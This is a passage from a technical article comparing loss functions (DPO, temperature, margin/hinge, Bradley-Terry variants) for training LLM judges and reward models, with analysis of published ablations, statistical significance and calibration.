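| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| No SFT in the total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adam preserves most of the difference between the losses unless the verdict gradient is much larger than the SFT gradient. R seems more likely to be small than large, because there is only one verdict token after several hundred reasoning tokens, but a developer would have to measure it. A strong verdict loss also weakens training on the reasoning. At R = 1, the margin loss increases Adam's denominator enough to cut SFT's contribution to the update by 29%.

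### One family with three settings

The logistic and hinge losses are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Dividing the logistic loss by β gives (1/β) · log(1 + e^(−βΔ)), which one can rewrite as

max(0, −Δ) + (1/β) · log(1 + e^(−β|Δ|)).

The first term is a hinge with its bend at zero. The second is always positive. It peaks at (log 2)/β when the gap is zero and shrinks as the gap moves away from zero in either direction. The scaled logistic loss is therefore at most (log 2)/β above the hinge. This maximum is 6.9 at β = 0.1, 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.069 at β = 10, and it tends to zero as β grows.

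Replacing Δ with Δ − γ moves the bend to γ. With a weight w in front, one formula then covers all the losses in the first table:

L = (w/β) · log(1 + e^(β(γ − Δ))), with learning signal w · σ(β(γ − Δ)).

| Loss | Strength w | Sharpness β | Target γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Margin | 1 | tends to infinity | 10 |

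The DPO and margin losses differ in all three columns. Many losses fall between them, and nobody has tried those on this judge. One example is the loss with w = 1, β = 1 and γ = 10. Its signal is above 0.99 at a gap of 3, 0.88 at a gap of 8 and 0.12 at a gap of 12, much like a hinge with a rounded bend.

As β falls towards zero with w fixed, the signal approaches w/2 at every gap, so the loss approaches a straight line, apart from a constant. At β = 0.1 the DPO loss is already nearly straight for gaps between −3 and 3, where its signal stays between 0.043 and 0.057. A hinge loss with a margin of 10 is exactly straight over that range. At these settings the DPO loss has a much smaller slope than the margin loss, but its shape looks more like the margin loss than like cross-entropy.

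Generalized Preference Optimization, a 2024 framework described in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), allows the loss to be any convex function of the gap relative to the reference model. The logistic function gives DPO and a hinge gives a loss like SLiC-HF's. IPO's squared loss is (Δ − Δ_ref − 1/(2β))², so β sets its target gap. With β = 0.1 and no reference model, the target is 5 and the slope at a gap of zero has magnitude 10, 200 times that of the DPO loss. At a gap of 8, IPO's slope is 6, which pushes the gap back down. A smaller β weakens DPO's initial push but strengthens IPO's, so using the same β for both does not make a comparison fair. Hu and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that no loss in this family can both improve a model where its reference is poor and leave it unchanged where the reference is already ideal.

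When the labels never conflict, the shape of the mapping function may not affect the ideal judge. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, analysed a hinge loss plus a weighted SFT term, which is nearly the form of CompassJudger-2's total loss. They proved that if each possible answer is always right or always wrong, adding the hinge does not change the SFT optimum, for any finite margin and any positive SFT weight. A judge with one correct verdict per prompt meets this condition, and the optimum is to give that verdict with certainty. The proof assumes that the model can set its probabilities separately for each prompt. A real judge shares its weights across prompts and trains for a limited time (one pass through the data, for CompassJudger-2), so the mapping function can still affect the trained judge through the order and strength of the updates.

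### The two roles of β

In the usual DPO loss, w and β are the same number. Kruzhilov separates β's effect on the step size from its effect on how quickly the signal fades. The original theory suggests that a smaller β lets the model move further from its reference, but a smaller β also makes the steps smaller.

To see which effect is stronger, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences between chat answers. These runs used plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, because Adam would have hidden the role of step size. The table lists some of the results on held-out pairs, with distance from the reference measured as KL divergence per token.

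| β | KL divergence from the reference | Average gap relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The model moved furthest at an intermediate β. Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that a pair stops mattering once its signal falls below some threshold c. Solving β · σ(−βm) = c for the relative gap m gives

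m = (1/β) · log(β/c − 1).

If β is below 2c, the signal is too weak from the start and the model does not move. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6c and shrinks above that. With c ≈ 0.0006, the formula follows the shape of the measured averages, but only after its values are scaled down to about a third. Kruzhilov estimated c from the same runs, so the fit shows that the explanation is consistent with them but does not show that it predicts new cases. These gaps are between whole answers, and the values of β do not transfer to a verdict token.

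The double role also makes loss values misleading. On another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov doubled β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. After the first pass through the data, the two settings' validation losses stayed within 0.005 of each other, but one model was about three times as far from the reference model as the other. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

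Comparing versions of a judge by loss makes sense only if the developer evaluates the same loss for all of them. A judge with a gap of 2.94 has a loss of 0.56 under the DPO mapping, 0.44 under the two-verdict temperature mapping and 0.05 under cross-entropy, though it is equally good in each case.

Kruzhilov's remedy divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant, so that the loss is zero when the relative gap is zero. This leaves the optimum unchanged. With the learning rate adjusted to match, the new loss produced nearly the same models as the old one, and eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference in chat quality. The change lets a developer tune w and β separately. For a judge, the developer has to do this through the weight on the verdict loss, because changing the learning rate would also change how the model learns the reasoning tokens.

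### Holding the signal steady during training

In Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, β changes as training proceeds. Their "learning signal" is σ(−βm), without the extra factor of β, where m is the average gap of a batch relative to the reference model. This quantity normally falls as the gaps grow. Once it has fallen to a set threshold, their method updates β at every step:

new β = β · e^(−η(βm − z)).

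Here z is the target for βm, and η sets how fast β adjusts. If βm rises above z, β falls. With z = 0.4, as in their tests of different starting values, the rule holds the signal near 0.40.

Even if σ(−βm) stays constant, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap changes with β. If the average gap doubles from 40 to 80, the rule lowers β from 0.01 to 0.005, and the slope falls from 0.004 to 0.002. Adam would offset much of that decline, but the pairs would still be weighted more evenly, because a lower β makes the signal less sensitive to each pair's gap.

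Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback with this method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2% for DPO, 10.1% for SLiC-HF and 8.6% for IPO. Schedules that changed β along a preset curve reached at most 20.3%, so adjusting β to the actual gaps seems to help. Qu and colleagues also varied the starting β. In the last row below, they raised the later signal target to make up for signal lost early in training.

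| Win rate (%) by starting β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed β | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| LSC-DPO with compensation | – | 21.5 | 21.1 | 20.4 | 19.7 |

The first row shows why comparing losses at a single setting can mislead. SimPO scored 19.7% in the same experiments. DPO scored half a point lower than SimPO at β = 0.01, but less than half as much at β = 0.1, the value used in CompassJudger-2. A researcher who tried only β = 0.1 would conclude that the DPO loss is much worse, when most of the deficit comes from β.

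### A fair test

A fair comparison of the losses for a judge would start by giving each one the same competing tokens, which CompassJudger-2 did not do. If those tokens are only "A" and "B", the DPO and temperature losses become the same function, so one sweep over β covers both. A second round could give every loss the same ten tokens to test whether the extra tokens help.

The losses should also be matched in strength. To match cross-entropy's signal of 0.5 at a gap of zero, the DPO loss needs a weight of 10, the temperature loss 5 and the margin loss 0.5. But the right weights depend on where the gaps are. If a judge's gaps were spread equally over the five values in the first table, the average signal would be 0.286 for cross-entropy, 0.040 for DPO, 0.068 for temperature and 0.8 for margin. Matching cross-entropy would then take weights of about 7.1, 4.2 and 0.36. It is safer to measure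 the gradient norm of each verdict loss alone on a sample of training judgments before training, then choose weights that make the norms equal. Either all versions should keep ordinary cross-entropy at the verdict, or all should replace it.

The test also needs a control that changes only the strength of the loss, such as cross-entropy with extra weight on the verdict token. Zhang and colleagues derive such a loss when they add L_PG to L_SFT, but their published comparison includes only the three reshaped losses and a baseline with no extra loss. If cross-entropy at 2, 5 or 20 times its normal weight matched the margin loss, the hinge shape would have contributed little.

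The gaps change during training, so matching the losses at the start is not enough. Each loss also needs a sweep over its own parameter and its weight, with the same number of trials for each loss. Sarangi and Sinha give an example from document retrieval. They fine-tuned a small language model with five margins from 0.1 to 10 and nine SFT weights, from three starting checkpoints, and averaged the results over three random seeds. High margins gave higher rewards than low ones. The hinge versions beat SFT alone only when the SFT term had a large weight, so a test at one badly chosen setting would have ranked the hinge below SFT. From the earliest checkpoint, the hinge with SFT reached an average reward of 0.683, against 0.647 for SFT alone and 0.527 for DPO with SFT.

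A team should train the best settings for each loss with several seeds, using the same seeds and data order across losses so that differences in batches don't affect the comparison. Three seeds can be enough to detect a gap of several points, but not one of half a point. To save compute, the team could run the full sweep once with a small judge, choose the best settings on held-out pairs, and repeat only those with more seeds. It should not use the benchmarks to choose the settings.

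## What experiments on judges and reward models found

The most direct evidence on the three mapping functions comes from CompassJudger-2's ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the training and keeps the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter judge separately with the DPO loss, the temperature loss and the margin loss, and once with none of them as a baseline. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and made one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 512 examples per batch.

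### The four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built JudgerBenchV2 themselves. It has 100 user queries in each of ten scenarios, and the judge compares answers from ten chat models with answers from GPT-4o-mini. The majority opinion of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B counts as correct. The score also includes a penalty for ranking the ten chat models differently from how these three large models rank them. The published formula subtracts this penalty from the accuracy, but the detailed results fit an average of the accuracy and 100 minus the penalty. For the finished 7B judge, the accuracy is 78.04 and 100 minus the penalty is 43.00, which average to the reported 60.52.

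*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can recognise the correct answer to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Each pair contains a right answer and a wrong one from the same model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this measure consistent accuracy. A judge that guesses independently each time would score 25%. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) lists 350 pairs written by GPT models and 270 by Claude models. Zhang and colleagues evidently used both sets, because all the scores in the ablation correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 620.

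RMB covers 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios, mostly with real user queries. It contains single pairs and "best-of-N" lists, each with one good answer and at least two worse ones. A judge passes a list only if it prefers the good answer to every other answer.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat contains easy conversations and Chat Hard contains difficult ones. Safety compares refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning compares right and wrong solutions in maths and code. The overall score is the mean of the four category scores.

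| Judge | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 57.14 | 23.23 | 69.03 | 79.69 | 57.27 |
| Baseline | 60.20 | 61.77 | 68.13 | 89.50 | 69.90 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 60.56 | 61.13 | 66.35 | 90.07 | 69.53 |
| Temperature, τ = 5 | 59.43 | 62.42 | 67.77 | 90.25 | 69.97 |
| Margin, γ = 10 | 60.52 | 63.06 | 73.90 | 90.96 | 72.11 |

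Most of the improvement came from the training data and ordinary SFT, which raised the average by 12.6 points. The margin loss, the best of the mapping functions, added another 2.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct verdicts significantly improves the judge, but only the margin loss results support this. The DPO loss lowered the average by 0.37 points, and the temperature loss raised it by 0.07.

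### Where the margin loss gained

| Change from the baseline | DPO | Temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | −1.78 | −0.36 | +5.77 |
| RewardBench | +0.57 | +0.75 | +1.46 |
| JudgeBench | −0.64 | +0.65 | +1.29 |
| JudgerBenchV2 | +0.36 | −0.77 | +0.32 |

RMB supplies about two thirds of the margin loss's average gain. Without it, the gain shrinks from 2.21 points to 1.02.

On JudgeBench, the baseline judged 383 of 620 pairs correctly and the margin version 391, a gain of 8 pairs, or 1.29 points. Whether that gain could be chance depends on how often exactly one of the two judges was right. If that happened on 62 pairs, and each was equally likely to favour either judge, the typical difference would be √62, or about 8 pairs, so the observed gain would be ordinary. A sign test would find the gain significant at the 5% level only if the judges had differed on 12 pairs or fewer, which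 is unlikely for two separately trained judges that each write out their reasoning.

The RewardBench gain is harder to dismiss but still uncertain. *RM-R1* (2025) gives the category sizes as 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 pairs. Because the overall score weights the categories equally, a pair in the smallest category counts four times as much as a pair in the largest. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of test questions, is about 0.6 points for the margin judge. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.9 points, so a gain of 1.46 would be suggestive at best. It would be smaller if the judges tended to fail on the same pairs, but Zhang and colleagues do not publish how often they did.

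Scores on JudgerBenchV2 barely changed. Half of the score depends on how the judge ranks only ten models, so a few close comparisons can shift the result by more than 0.32.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Retraining the same judge with another random seed would also change its scores, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs. The DPO and temperature results give a rough idea of this variation. If the temperature softmax covers only the two verdicts, the two losses are the same function with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Their scores differ by 1.13 points on JudgerBenchV2, 1.29 on JudgeBench and 1.42 on RMB, with the temperature version ahead on two and behind on one. Doubling β may explain part of these differences. Still, differences of about a point seem common between similar versions of this judge, and only the RMB gain is clearly larger.

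### Why RMB might have moved

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 17,131 pairs and 3,786 best-of-N lists, drawn from about 3,000 prompts. At this size, the standard error is below one point, even allowing for pairs that share a prompt. The choice of questions therefore cannot explain a 5.77-point jump, although a baseline run that scored low by chance might.

RMB's scoring magnifies small differences in accuracy. CompassJudger-2's RMB score is the average of its accuracy on pairs and its accuracy on lists, which are 80.58% and 67.23% for the margin version. Suppose every list has two worse answers, the judge must prefer the best answer to both, and its errors are independent. A judge that is right on 77% of pairs then passes 59% of lists and scores 68. At 81.5% on pairs, it passes 66% of lists and scores 74. An improvement of 4.5 points per comparison is enough to produce the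 whole jump, though this is still three times the gain on RewardBench.

The baseline's RMB score is also oddly low. At 68.13, it is below the untrained model's 69.03, although the same training raised the RewardBench score by almost 10 points. Other judges of similar size in the paper's main comparison mostly score between 71 and 73 on RMB, so the margin version's 73.90 is only slightly above the usual range. The margin loss may therefore have prevented some harm that training did to the other versions' RMB scores, rather than making the judge unusually good at RMB.

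More consistent verdicts could be part of the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rejection-sampled data from training, the RMB score fell, and they attributed this to "lower judge consistency". A wide gap can make a verdict more stable. For example, a change of wording that shifts the gap by 4 towards the wrong verdict reverses a verdict with a gap of 3 but not one with a gap of 10. However, the JudgeBench score should then have improved too, because JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, and it rose by only 8 pairs. The judge also writes new reasoning whenever the prompt changes, and a strong link between reasoning and verdict doesn't make the reasoning consistent.

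The split between pairs and lists offers little support either. The margin version's accuracy drops by 13.4 points from pairs to lists, compared with 12.3 points for RISE-Judge-7B, which its developers trained with DPO on whole judgments. Zhang and colleagues give this split only for the margin version, so we can't tell whether the other losses did worse mainly on lists.

Unreadable verdicts may also explain the baseline's low RMB score. The older CompassJudger-1-7B scored 47.40% on RMB's pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring counts outputs with no usable verdict as errors. If we start from the margin version's accuracies and again assume two worse answers per list, about 5.5% more unusable outputs would lower the score to the baseline's. Starting from the DPO version, it would take about 7%. These outputs would have to be concentrated in RMB, since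 the other benchmarks show no similar drop. That is possible because harmful requests supply 41% of RMB's pairs, and Zhou and colleagues found that generative judges sometimes gave neutral outputs on them because of their safety training. The margin loss could help by pushing down other tokens among the ten most likely at the verdict position, but ordinary cross-entropy also pushes down stray tokens, so this doesn't explain why the baseline did badly. Counting each version's unreadable, contradictory and wrong verdicts would largely establish the cause.

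GPT-4 graded the answers to produce RMB's labels, so a higher RMB score also means only closer agreement with GPT-4. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with those labels on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. Some of the jump could therefore come from matching GPT-4's preferences rather than human ones.

The larger judge, CompassJudger-2-32B, also used the margin loss by default. It scores 72.98 on RMB, while its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores 74.99 without any judge training. The margin loss did not prevent a decline at this size, but without a 32B baseline we can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

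The paper's figures for RMB are also inconsistent. The judge Con-J scores 71.50 in the main comparison but 79.50 in the detailed results, where its accuracy is 84.80% on pairs and 74.20% on lists. This 8-point difference is larger than the effect attributed to the margin loss. If the higher figure is right, Con-J beats every version of CompassJudger-2 on this benchmark.

Even a real gain would not show that the hinge shape caused it. Zhang and colleagues tried only one value each of β, τ and γ, and do not explain how they chose them. The margin loss also covered ten tokens while the DPO loss covered two, and the margin loss had a gradient about 20 times as large at a gap of zero.

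### Skywork-Reward: eight losses on scalar scores

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on a scalar reward model in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained the chat version of Gemma-2-27B, with a new output layer, for two passes over about 80,000 public preference pairs, using batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the RewardBench results for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and seven alternatives.

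| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
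| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Separate cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, the Bradley-Terry loss has the highest average, but the temperature version beats it in three of the four categories. These results don't support their claim that Bradley-Terry consistently outperforms the alternatives. It leads overall because it scores 1.5 points higher in Chat, a difference of about five of that category's 358 pairs. The standard error of an average near 93.8 is about 0.5 points, so the first five losses in the table are practically tied.

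The losses at the bottom of the table differ more, and their formulas suggest why. Separate cross-entropy does not use the gap at all:

L = −log σ(r⁺) − log(1 − σ(r⁻)).

The separate loss trains every preferred answer to score above zero and every dispreferred answer to score below zero, whatever the prompt. If the preferred answer scores 5 and the other scores 2, the order is right and the Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.05. The separate loss is 2.13, nearly all of it because the worse answer scores above zero. But that answer may be good, just not as good as the preferred one. This could explain why the Chat score fell to 74.9 while Safety rose to 94.0, since an answer to a dangerous request is more often acceptable or unacceptable on its own.

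Margin mean squared error is (r⁺ − r⁻ − m)², where m is the target gap. Like IPO's loss, it penalizes gaps above the target as well as below it, so it pushes easy and difficult pairs toward the same gap.

The tempered log loss replaces the logarithm with a power of the probability p = σ(r⁺ − r⁻):

L = (1 − p^(1−t))/(1 − t), with t below zero.

Its learning signal is p^(1−t) · (1 − p). Liu and colleagues do not give their value of t, but with t = −1, a pair that the model ranks wrongly with 95% confidence has a signal of only 0.002, compared with 0.95 under Bradley-Terry, so the loss almost ignores the model's worst mistakes. This version scored highest on Chat and nearly lowest on Chat Hard, as one would expect if the model learned little from the difficult pairs.

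The two focal losses, which weight pairs in much the same way as AdaJudge, scored within half a point of Bradley-Terry. The focal loss with a penalty leaves wrongly ranked pairs at full weight.

The paper does not report the hinge margin or the temperature, or whether the team tuned them. All the losses with a free setting may therefore have been at a disadvantage to Bradley-Terry, which has none. Liu and colleagues also found that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. Removing them raised the 27B model's score from 93.8 to 94.3, a change as large as the difference between the hinge and Bradley-Terry losses. The improvement is surprising, and the team suspects that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences.

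Developers continued to use the Bradley-Terry loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describe it as the default objective and the standard recipe. Its wide use is weak evidence that it is the best loss, since developers may keep it because it is convenient and has no settings to tune.

### HelpSteer2-Preference: a margin or a weight

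Preference data sometimes records how much better one answer is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested two ways of using this information in a scalar reward model. The team, mostly at Nvidia, asked three to five annotators per pair whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better, which gives a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. After they removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear preference, 6,766 training pairs remained. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the losses are

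regular: −log σ(Δ),

margin: −log σ(Δ − m),

scaled: −m · log σ(Δ).

The margin version is the Llama 2 loss, a logistic loss with a target gap rather than a hinge loss. The scaled version multiplies each pair's loss by its preference strength, so a pair with strength 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

The paper compares the losses for several pairs. For a pair that annotators marked as "much better" (m = 3) and that the model already orders correctly (Δ = 1), the regular loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31, the margin loss is −log σ(1 − 3) = −log σ(−2) = 2.13, and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. The next table adds two other gaps and gives the learning signal in brackets.

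| Score gap Δ | Regular | Margin, m = 3 | Scaled, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |

At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses have gradients of almost the same size, though their values are far apart. Under the scaled loss, as under the regular loss, the gradient for a serious mistake (a gap of −3) is 20 times as large as for a pair the model already separates well (a gap of 3). Under the margin loss, it is only twice as large. Adding a margin therefore directs much of the training towards widening gaps that are already in the right direction, while scaling keeps the emphasis on mistakes and gives more weight to clear preferences.

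Wang and colleagues worry that the high margin loss on correctly ranked pairs could push the model away from correct predictions. The gradient from such a pair widens its gap in the right direction, so the loss can't harm the prediction on that pair. It could only do harm indirectly, if large updates from these pairs interfere with other pairs that share the same weights.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was trained with each loss from two starting points. One was the chat model with a new output layer, and the other was a regression model already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

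| RewardBench average | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the chat model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| From the regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any preference training, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. The averages in the first row are equal, but the scores differ widely by category. The margin loss raised Safety from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered Reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8.

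The scaled loss scored highest from both starting points, beating the next best loss by 1.2 and 0.7 points. The same result from two starting points is more convincing than a single comparison, but the selection procedure weakens the evidence. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates per loss, evaluated up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score. Each reported score is therefore the highest of up to 12 results on RewardBench itself, which inflates all the scores and makes small differences between them less meaningful. When the team removed 42 training prompts that partly matched RewardBench prompts, their scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

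When applied to a chat model, none of the same three DPO variants was clearly best. On AlpacaEval 2, the regular, margin and scaled versions had win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Scaling may help only reward models, or its benefit may be too small to detect with this test.

Others have adopted the scaled form, sometimes calling it a margin loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10. It takes these values from INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model whose developers had GPT-4o rate the strength of each preference. Anyone comparing results for "margin" losses has to check whether the number is inside the logistic function or multiplies the loss.

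Wang and colleagues also trained judges on the same pairs, using ordinary cross-entropy. A judge that wrote a justification in the annotators' style before its verdict reached 88.1% on RewardBench, and one that wrote only the verdict reached 90.0%. Both scored below the weakest scalar model, which reached 91.5%. Annotators' free-form notes are probably poor examples of reasoning to learn from, so these results are weak evidence about judges trained on reasoning written by a language model, as in CompassJudger-2.

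### How much the loss matters next to the data and the starting model

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting model matters in a larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the HelpSteer2 data twice, once with the Bradley-Terry loss on preferences and once with regression on ratings. Among models of similar size, replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative improved RewardBench scores by up to 14%.

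Regression did far better than Bradley-Terry in nearly all of these small models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 83.2% with regression and 68.7% with Bradley-Terry, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 86.5% and 76.1%. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why regression can teach ranking. Lowering the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the model misorders a pair. For instance, if every predicted score is within 0.5 of the true one, the model must correctly rank any two answers whose true scores differ by more than 1.

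But the gap between the two methods depends on more than the choice of loss. At 70 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found regression and the scaled loss about equal, at 93.0% and 92.7%. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on their 80,000 pairs and reached 92.5%, 24 points more than Ahrabian and colleagues reached with the same model and loss. Ahrabian and colleagues made one pass through fewer than 7,000 pairs for Bradley-Terry and two passes through the ratings for regression. Their Bradley-Terry models had probably not finished learning, since even on the easy Chat category the Llama model reached only 78.2%, compared with 95.3% for regression.

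The next table puts the effect of the loss beside other changes that these teams tested.

| Change | Starting model | Effect on RewardBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge instead of Bradley-Terry (Liu and colleagues) | Gemma-2-27B | −0.5 |
| Removing prompts that may overlap with the test | Gemma-2-27B | +0.5 |
| 80,000 selected pairs instead of all 378,000 | Gemma-2-27B | +1.2 |
| 80,000 selected pairs instead of another public set of 700,000 | Gemma-2-27B | +5.7 |
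| Scaled instead of regular Bradley-Terry (Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B | +1.2 |
| Keeping pairs on which annotators disagreed widely | Llama-3.1-70B | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama-3.1-8B, with Bradley-Terry (Ahrabian and colleagues) | – | +7.4 |

Switching between reasonable losses usually changes the score by about a point or less, while better data or a better starting model can change it by five points or more. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from checking labels than from tuning a hinge loss.

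### Why the judge and scalar results can both hold

The margin loss was the best of the three losses for CompassJudger-2, but the hinge loss was slightly worse than Bradley-Terry for Skywork-Reward. The two comparisons share only one benchmark, RewardBench, and the conflict there is small. The hinge loss gained 1.46 points in the judge and lost 0.5 in the scalar model, and chance could account for much of both differences. The judge's large gain was on RMB, which Liu and colleagues did not use in their loss comparison for Skywork-Reward.

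The margins also mean different things, because a required gap fixes the odds of a verdict but not the scale of a scalar model's scores. Two scalar models trained with hinge losses, one requiring a gap of 1 and the other a gap of 10, can therefore end up with the same rankings at different scales if training lasts long enough and nothing penalises large scores.

A scalar model's output layer starts with random weights, so it has to learn scoring entirely from the preference loss. CompassJudger-2 started from a chat model that could already compare answers, and SFT on the filtered judgments trained that skill further, so an additional loss at the verdict can only adjust it. The HelpSteer2 results suggest that the starting model matters. The margin loss tied with the regular loss when training started from the chat model and scored 0.3 points higher when it started from the regression model,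 although a difference that small could be chance.

The strength of the loss may be the most important difference. In Skywork-Reward, the preference loss is the only loss, so the optimiser largely cancels its strength and the comparison is mostly about shape. CompassJudger-2's verdict losses differ in both shape and strength. Both results would make sense if shape had little effect and the weight on the verdict had more. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss also fits this explanation, because it keeps the logistic shape and changes only how much each pair counts, which the optimiser cannot cancel. The ten competing tokens are an equally plausible cause of the judge's gain. Scalar models cannot be used to test this, because they have no verdict token and no other tokens competing with it.

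## Effects on confidence, close calls and wrong labels

Benchmark scores depend only on which answer a judge prefers, so two judges with the same score can differ widely in how sure they are. A calibrated judge is correct in 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. Where people reasonably disagree, the probability a judge assigns to an answer should match the share of people who prefer it.

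### A pair on which annotators disagree

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and the training data contains labels from many of them. The judge gives its verdict without reasoning first. If Δ is the gap in favour of A and ℓ is the loss at a given gap, the average loss is

0.7 · ℓ(Δ) + 0.3 · ℓ(−Δ).

For cross-entropy, the slope of this average is σ(Δ) − 0.7, which is zero when the judge gives A a probability of 70%, at a gap of Δ = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. For the DPO loss, the slope is zero when σ(βΔ) = 0.7, so the gap settles at about 0.85/β. With β = 0.1, the gap is about 8.5, and the judge gives A a probability of 99.98%.

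For the hinge with γ = 10, labels for A push the gap up with strength 0.7 and labels for B push it down with strength 0.3 while the gap is between −10 and 10. The gap therefore rises to 10, where the labels for A stop pushing. It also settles at 10 if 51% or 99% of annotators prefer A. If they split evenly, the average loss is flat between −10 and 10, so the gap can end up anywhere in that range.

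The table shows where each loss settles, both alone and added to ordinary cross-entropy, since the CompassJudger-2 paper allows either reading.

| Loss at the verdict | Gap, alone | Probability of A, alone | Probability of A, added to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 8.5 | 99.98% | 72% |
| Temperature, τ = 5, two verdicts | 4.2 | 98.6% | 73% |
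| Margin, γ = 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% |

Cross-entropy therefore keeps the DPO and temperature losses close to the true share but cannot stop the hinge from overshooting it. A short training run may not reach these end points. At a gap of zero, the net push towards A is 0.2 for cross-entropy, 0.4 for the hinge and only 0.02 for DPO.

Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to minimise its average. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) lists the logistic loss as proper and the hinge loss as not proper. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that a loss on probabilities leads to the right decision at every threshold only if it is strictly proper. The hinge is reliable only at a threshold of 50%, so a developer can use it to pick the winner, but not to accept a verdict only when 80% of people would agree.

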